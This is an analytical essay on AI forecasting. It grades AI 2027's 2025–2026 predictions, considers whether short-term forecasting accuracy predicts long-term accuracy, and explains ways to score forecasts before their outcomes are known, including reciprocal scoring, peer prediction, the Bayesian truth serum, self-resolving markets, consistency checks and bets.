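Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the next scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In the story, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than humans by the end of that year. The scenario includes many numerical predictions for 2025 and 2026, which its authors have graded twice.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A pace of 100% means that a measure moved as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had it reaching $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took about six months to get there, which is a third of the predicted pace.

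The 65% figure is easy to understand and gives a rough idea of whether events are following the scenario, but it combines measures that moved very differently. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, which a reader could not tell from the 65% alone.

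The result also depends on how the authors averaged. Seven of their 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. To keep computing power from dominating, they first averaged within each category, which gave between 58% and 66%. They chose this method after the results were in. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

These differences matter because the authors use the pace to adjust their timelines. The scenario puts the automation of coding about 21 months after its publication. At 58% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 36 and the milestone moves to about April 2028. At 84%, they become 25 and the milestone moves to about May 2027, so the same 15 results can give dates almost a year apart. This calculation assumes a constant pace. When the authors allowed for slower growth in computing power and research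 staff, their estimate for a 65% pace moved from late 2027 to mid-2028.

Some grades depend on corrections to the original figures. METR's time horizon for coding tasks, measured at 80% reliability, was at 66% of the pace shown in a graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. The pace was 104% when compared with a typical run of the authors' forecasting model that matched the scenario's speed.

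The very low grade for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, came mostly from a revised estimate of uplift at the start of 2025 and much less from slow progress since then, according to a reply on Second Thoughts by one of the scenario's authors. After the scenario came out, METR ran a randomised trial and found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The authors then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of that year. For example, if they had originally thought the speedup was 1.3 times and would reach 1.5, but now think it rose from 1.1 to 1.3, the gain is as large as predicted. Measured from the original starting point, however, it is zero.

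*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives new grades, which put reality at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Progress did not necessarily speed up, because the update also changed the list of predictions. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and split the uplift estimate into public and internal versions. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but a forecaster's record should keep every prediction that has resolved, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, which this update leaves out.

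Other people graded the same scenario differently. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written around October 2025, put reality "roughly one month behind". Six months had passed, so progress would be at about 83% of the scenario's pace.

### What probabilities would have added

*AI 2027* follows a single path and does not claim that events will happen exactly as written. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland describes a trade-off between making the story plausible and making it detailed. He says its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Events should arrive later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median about half the time. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace could therefore be an ordinary result for such a forecaster, or a serious miss for someone who was nearly sure of the dates.

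Suppose two people had predicted a median of 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025. One gave an 80% interval of 83% to 87%, and the other gave 75% to 95%. Both have the same percentage of pace. If their distributions were bell-shaped, the actual score of 74.5% would give the first a CRPS of 9.6 percentage points and the second 6.7. The second forecaster does better because she was less certain. The same rule could compare both with a sceptic or with a formula that extends the trend.

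Some of the scenario's co-authors took part in AI Digest's survey, so their forecasts there can be compared with other people's. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, co-authors Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo came 16th and 41st out of 413, and their colleague Jonas Vollmer came 10th. These are only the staff members who agreed to publish their names, and Kokotajlo answered before OpenAI announced o3, while the other two answered afterwards. The rankings are still better evidence of forecasting skill than the 65%, because they compare the three with hundreds of people on the same questions. All three did worst where progress was slower than they had expected, Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench.

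### Several misses or one

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave each of the four AI results a higher probability than the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but the same general advances in language models probably contributed to all of them. If the superforecasters made one mistake, about the overall pace of progress, the fair ratio is closer to that for a single question, which is between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

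The contests also overlap, so anyone who counts every published report of forecasters underestimating AI will count some surprises twice. MATH and MMLU appeared in both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament, and Minerva surprised forecasters in both. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only slightly above what Minerva had already scored, because they had missed Minerva's announcement.

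A single error about pace does not explain all the misses. In the 2025 survey, forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench, although both involve computer code. In Steinhardt's first year, progress was slower than expected on resisting altered images and faster than expected on mathematics. The direction of the errors also varies by forecaster. The 2022 superforecasters predicted too little progress, while *AI 2027*, written by people who were among those expecting the fastest progress, mostly predicted too much.

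### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants in its tournament who made more accurate short-term forecasts held different views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-term accuracy therefore gives no reason to trust the worried participants over the unworried ones, or the reverse. Nobody can check yet whether the participants who were more accurate in the short term will also be more accurate about 2100.

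AI Digest's survey gave a similar result for timelines. People who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. The difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about timelines, because one of them thinks those scores are weak evidence of ability to do real work. More benchmark questions would not settle that disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that such AI is decades away.

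A small error can also grow over time. In 2020, Cotra published a model of when AI would transform the economy, based on trends in computing. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten later reviewed it, and a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes his review. He found that her forecasts of spending and of the price of computing were close, but that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. Projections based on those two rates would differ by a factor of 2.3 after one year, 65 after five years and more than 4,000 after ten. Alexander reports that measured rates vary by a factor of ten depending on the task, so a one-year check might not have revealed the error.

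Evidence from outside AI is limited and mostly older. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser concluded that past attempts reveal little about whether long-range forecasting can work. Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade or came without probabilities. In 2023, Philip Tetlock and co-authors published a study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy also declined faster on the topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. That is some reason to think that short-run skill in a subject can carry over to longer forecasts on it. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, unlike AI so far.

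Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, when the institute will be able to compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

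## Scoring forecasts whose outcomes are not yet known

An organiser who asks about the year 2100 and wants to pay forecasters this year has to score them without knowing the outcome. The organiser can score each forecaster's answers against other people's forecasts, or check whether those answers are consistent with one another.

### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate groups and paying each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster who thinks the other group is skilled and honest should expect its median to be close to her own best guess at the truth. The organiser can pay as soon as both groups have answered, so forecasters have no reason to ignore catastrophes that would prevent later payment.

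Several answers can become self-fulfilling. In the paper's example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and each wins a prize if all three agree. Someone who makes no effort says zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If two of them say zero, the third should say zero too. This problem disappears if everyone knows that one of them always does the modelling, and expects anyone else who does it to get the same number.

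Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using what only they know. The mathematical model in the paper avoids this by assuming that forecasters have no information in common. If everyone instead combines a public clue with an equally reliable private one, as in the earlier example of nine forecasters, an honest forecast is halfway between the two. But a forecaster rewarded only for matching the others expects their private clues to fall, on average, halfway between her own and the public one, so she should give her private clue half the weight they give theirs. If everyone reasons this way, the weight falls to zero and they all report the public clue. If they care as much about being right as about matching, the weight settles at a third.

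Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. They gave five percentiles for each. One group competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy, and another for $100 prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group received no reward for accuracy. The errors below are group medians, on a scale where zero is the control group's mean and one unit is its standard deviation.

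| Group | Error of the middle forecast (lower is better) | Error across all five percentiles (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both rewards improved accuracy. The difference between them was not significant for the middle forecast (*p* = 0.40), but scoring against outcomes did better across all five percentiles (*p* = 0.03). The five-percentile measure is itself an ad hoc scheme, because it adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome. Someone who gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees when the outcome is 75 gets a penalty of 1,125, while someone who gives 80 five times gets 125. The result is therefore weak evidence of which reward produced better distributions.

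The participants in the experiment were predicting superforecasters, whom the researchers scored against real outcomes. As Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, the experiment therefore did not test two groups predicting each other. Participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be closer to the truth than they were, which would have given them a stronger reason to be honest than if they had been predicting a group like their own.

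In the paper's second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted US Covid deaths, both as things stood and under 13 possible policies. The teams ranked the policies' effects on 2020 deaths similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Both put a package of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order near the top, and the pooled forecasts implied that it would save over 40,000 lives.

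Nobody can check those policy estimates, but the forecasts without any new policy did resolve. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported almost 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The agreement between the teams shows that the method can give stable answers, but they can still be far too low. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs.

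### Paying for information about other people's answers

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller and co-authors proposed in 2005, uses the fact that a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose an organiser asks experts whether AI will probably be able to do most paid work by 2050. If the evidence for this is strong, 60% of experts will lean towards yes, and if it is weak, 20% will. Everyone starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely. An expert who leans towards yes then thinks there is a 75% chance that the evidence is strong. She expects 50% of the others to lean towards yes, while an expert who leans towards no expects 33%.

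The organiser treats a "yes" as a 50% forecast that another randomly chosen expert will say yes, and a "no" as a 33% forecast. A proper rule then scores the forecast against that other expert's answer. If the others are honest, an expert who answers honestly is scored on the forecast they actually believe, so honesty gives them the best expected score.

But the experts can earn more by agreeing to say no whatever they think. Each would then have a Brier penalty of 0.11, compared with an average of 0.23 if everyone were honest, and nobody would gain by being the only honest one. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers repeatedly played a simple game of this kind. They soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid better, while a group on fixed pay was more truthful. The game made coordination unusually easy, and honesty took no effort, which favoured fixed pay.

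Peer prediction also requires the organiser to know the experts' starting beliefs. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by asking each person for her own answer and for the share of others she expects to give each answer. Her answer earns

ln(share who gave that answer / typical predicted share)

where the typical predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. She gets a separate reward for predicting the shares accurately. An answer therefore earns points if it is more common than people expected. With honest experts, the scores in the example are:

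| Answer | Score if the evidence is strong (60% say yes) | Score if the evidence is weak (20% say yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 |

When 60% say yes, the typical prediction of that share is 42.5%, so answering yes scores ln(0.6/0.425), or 0.34. An expert who leans towards yes expects +0.11 from saying yes and −0.19 from saying no. One who leans towards no expects +0.05 from saying no and −0.28 from saying yes. Each expects a higher score from answering honestly, even if she thinks she is in the minority.

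The method needs many respondents and a fixed list of answers, so it cannot directly reward someone for saying 30% instead of 40%. It also cannot detect a consistent lie. If everyone who leans towards yes answers no, everyone who leans towards no answers yes, and they all adjust their predictions to match, they earn the same scores as they would for answering honestly.

According to Lehmann, researchers testing the truth serum usually told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the formula. That assurance often works. In one study, people who were asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings. Those who also received the assurance said 47%, close to the 44% given by people who really had to pay. As in the experiments on the binarized scoring rule, such results cannot show that people responded to the rule itself. The assurance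 may also be false, because honesty earns the most only if other people are honest too.

Prelec and others later used the same two questions to choose a group's answer rather than to pay individuals. They selected the answer that was more popular than people had predicted. MIT News reports that this reduced errors by 21.3% compared with majority voting, on subjects including state capitals, medical diagnoses and art prices. The researchers could check the answers on these subjects, so the result does not show that the method works for events decades away.

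### A market that settles on its own last forecast

In Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If it is *r*, a forecaster who moved the market from *q*₀ to *q* receives

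*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

Someone who moves the market from 30% to 50% earns 0.26 if the last forecast is 70% and loses 0.08 if it is 30%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because no forecast comes far enough after theirs to score them against.

If a forecaster is honest and later forecasters believe her, she should expect the last forecast to equal, on average, what she believes now. Later forecasters may revise up or down, but if she could predict which, she would already have changed her mind. However, she can influence the last forecast, and she scores better when it is close to 0% or 100%. If she and the last forecaster both say 90%, her log score is −0.33, compared with −0.69 if both say 50%. This gives her a reason to exaggerate in the hope that others will follow.

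The remedy is to have enough well-informed people forecast after her that their evidence outweighs her influence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far her expectation of the final forecast can differ from her own belief. If each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, 45 later clues are enough to keep the gap below one percentage point, and if the clues are right 90% of the time, 11 are enough. These are worst-case figures, so a real market might need fewer people.

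This design deals with one weakness of peer prediction. Under it, forecasters who all repeat the same forecast earn zero, because none of them improves on the one before. But the paper contains only proofs, and its authors say experiments are the most important next step.

### When honesty is still an equilibrium

Under a proper score, honesty is a forecaster's best strategy whatever other people do. When the score depends on other people's reports, honesty is at most an equilibrium, meaning that it is best for her if the others are honest. Each method also needs further conditions:

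| Method | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Everyone knows that someone will work hard, and expects careful work to lead to one answer |
| Peer prediction | People start with the same beliefs and learn from evidence in the same way, and the organiser knows both |
| Bayesian truth serum | People start with the same beliefs, and there are enough of them to measure how common each answer is |
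| Self-resolving market | People start with the same beliefs, and each has evidence that is independent of the others' once the outcome is given |

These conditions are doubtful for AI timelines. Forecasters disagree about the starting point, and they read the same papers and benchmark results. If that shared evidence is misleading, all four methods can reward people for agreeing on the wrong answer.

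The same risk applies when researchers use other forecasts to rank AI systems. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* compares each language model's forecast with a combination of other models' forecasts, pushed towards 0% or 100%. It reports that the resulting scores correlate strongly with scores based on outcomes. But suppose an event has a 40% chance and the combined forecast is 20%. A model that forecasts 40% gets a penalty of 0.04, while a model that forecasts 20% gets none. If researchers scored both models on the outcomes of many such events, the model that forecast 40% would have the lower penalty, by 0.04 on average. The method therefore works worst for a model that uses information the others have missed.

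Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this general kind and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. If an organiser can check some of the answers, it is safer to give every answer the same chance of being checked and award a proper score only to those that are. Forecasters then still do best by answering honestly, whatever others do. But the incentive is weaker, because each point is worth only a twentieth as much if the chance of a check is 5%.

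### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Some mistakes are visible before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first party wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A trader who sells her both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

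Incoherent forecasts also receive larger penalties than necessary under a proper rule. Her two Brier penalties add up to 0.52 if one of the two parties wins and 0.72 if neither does. Saying 50% for each would have given her a lower total, 0.50, in either case.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the trader's guaranteed profit to measure incoherence. They assumed that the forecaster trades under the log score, which makes errors near 0% and 100% more expensive. For forecasts *a* of an event and *b* of its opposite, the profit is

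−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.010, while forecasts of 89% and 1% give 0.057, even though the sum of each pair is ten points away from 100%.

The researchers applied ten checks to forecasting systems built on eight language models from 2024, then compared the results with the systems' Brier scores on resolved questions. A positive correlation in this table means less coherent systems were also less accurate.

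| Measure | Correlation on questions from forecasting sites | Correlation on questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The chances of A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks were only slightly better guides than a multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting. A second measure of incoherence did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The figure of 0.92 is the highest of many and comes from a small number of systems, so it probably overstates how well that check would work on new ones. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to do better at both tasks.

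The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the trader's profit. This made the model more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its coherence on other checks or its Brier score. A model can also pass some checks by answering 50% to everything. Coherence tests require few resources and give immediate results, and Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 of them on questions that resolve in 2028. They are better for finding bad forecasts than for rewarding good ones, because a forecaster who is certain of something false can be perfectly coherent.

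### Checking whether revisions are predictable

A forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her own revisions. If she says 40% today but expects, on average, to say 50% next month, she should say 50% now. Over many unrelated questions, her upward and downward revisions should therefore cancel out, and a rise one month should not make a rise the next month more likely.

The size of the revisions is also informative. If a forecast starts at *p* and ends at 0% or 100%, its squared revisions should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is 0.24 for a forecast that starts at 40%. A higher average suggests the forecaster overreacts to news. These tests can begin years before a question resolves, but a forecaster can pass the test of direction by never changing her forecast.

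Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date on Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. It is easy to misread such a series of revisions as a sign that forecasters had been too optimistic and should have seen the change coming.

But the median date usually moves later when nothing happens, because the early dates are ruled out. In August 2025 the median was 20 months away. If the forecasters' monthly hazard was constant, it was about 3.4%, and after 11 months without arrival the median would still be 20 months away, in March 2028. The passage of time would then explain 11 of the 16 months, and the other five would reflect a change of view.

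The rule about revisions applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, not to the median. In this example, the probability of arrival by April 2027 starts at 50%. It rises to 100% if the system arrives within 11 months, which has a 32% chance, and falls to 27% if it does not, so its expected value is still 50%. Rational forecasters would have expected the median to move later most of the time, and to prove too late when the system arrived early.

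The remaining five months are a single observation. Forecasters may have been too optimistic in 2025, or they may have been reasonable and then received disappointing news. The median can also drift predictably because new people join and some forecasters leave old forecasts unchanged, even if everyone is rational when they update. Testing for bias would take many such series, and those from other questions about AI would not be fully independent because they would reflect much of the same news.

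### Short-term questions that bear on long-term ones

An organiser can also choose short-term questions for what they reveal about a long-term one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and considers two possible indicators:

| Indicator by 2028 | Chance that it happens | Forecast for 2035 if it happens | Forecast for 2035 if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes most month-long software projects | 50% | 60% | 20% |
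| AI runs a large company alone | 5% | 90% | 37% |

The company outcome would change her forecast more if it happened, but it probably won't. One way to compare the indicators is by how much each would improve her expected Brier score on the 2035 question. That improvement equals the average squared revision to her forecast, which is 0.040 for the software projects and 0.013 for the company, so by this measure the software question is about three times as useful to her.

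A proper rule can score a forecaster's predictions about indicators in 2028, such as whether AI will complete certain software projects. The organiser can also check whether she then revises her 2035 AGI forecast as she said she would. But nobody can score the link between the indicator and AGI until much later. She might be right that AI will complete the projects but wrong that this makes AGI likely. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, people's short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

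Choosing good indicators is therefore itself a forecasting problem. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest measuring how well forecasters predict each other's judgments of which questions are informative. This rewards forecasters for working on the choice of questions, but it brings back the risk that they all agree on a poor question.

### Bets on timelines

A bet gives two people a financial stake in a disagreement long before anyone knows who is right. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in ten years if AGI has arrived by then. Someone who values money linearly and buys it for $30 shows that she thinks the chance is above 30%, but not whether she thinks it is 40% or 90%. A proper scoring rule gives her an incentive to report her exact probability.

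Refusing the ticket shows even less about what someone believes. At 5% interest, $30 grows to $49 in ten years, so someone who puts the probability at 40% and expects $40 from the ticket should leave her money in the bank. The two sides can reduce this problem by investing both stakes until the bet is settled. They still have to agree on what counts as AGI and who decides.

In the bet on a catastrophe described earlier, a sceptic pays the person who expects it $100 now, and she repays more if the deadline passes safely. Suppose the deadline is ten years away, she gives the catastrophe a 40% chance, he gives it 5%, and both can earn 5% interest elsewhere. Both would then expect to profit from any repayment between about $171 and $271. If he also thinks there is a 20% chance that she will fail to repay after a safe ten years, he needs at least $214, which removes over 40% of the range they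 could agree on.
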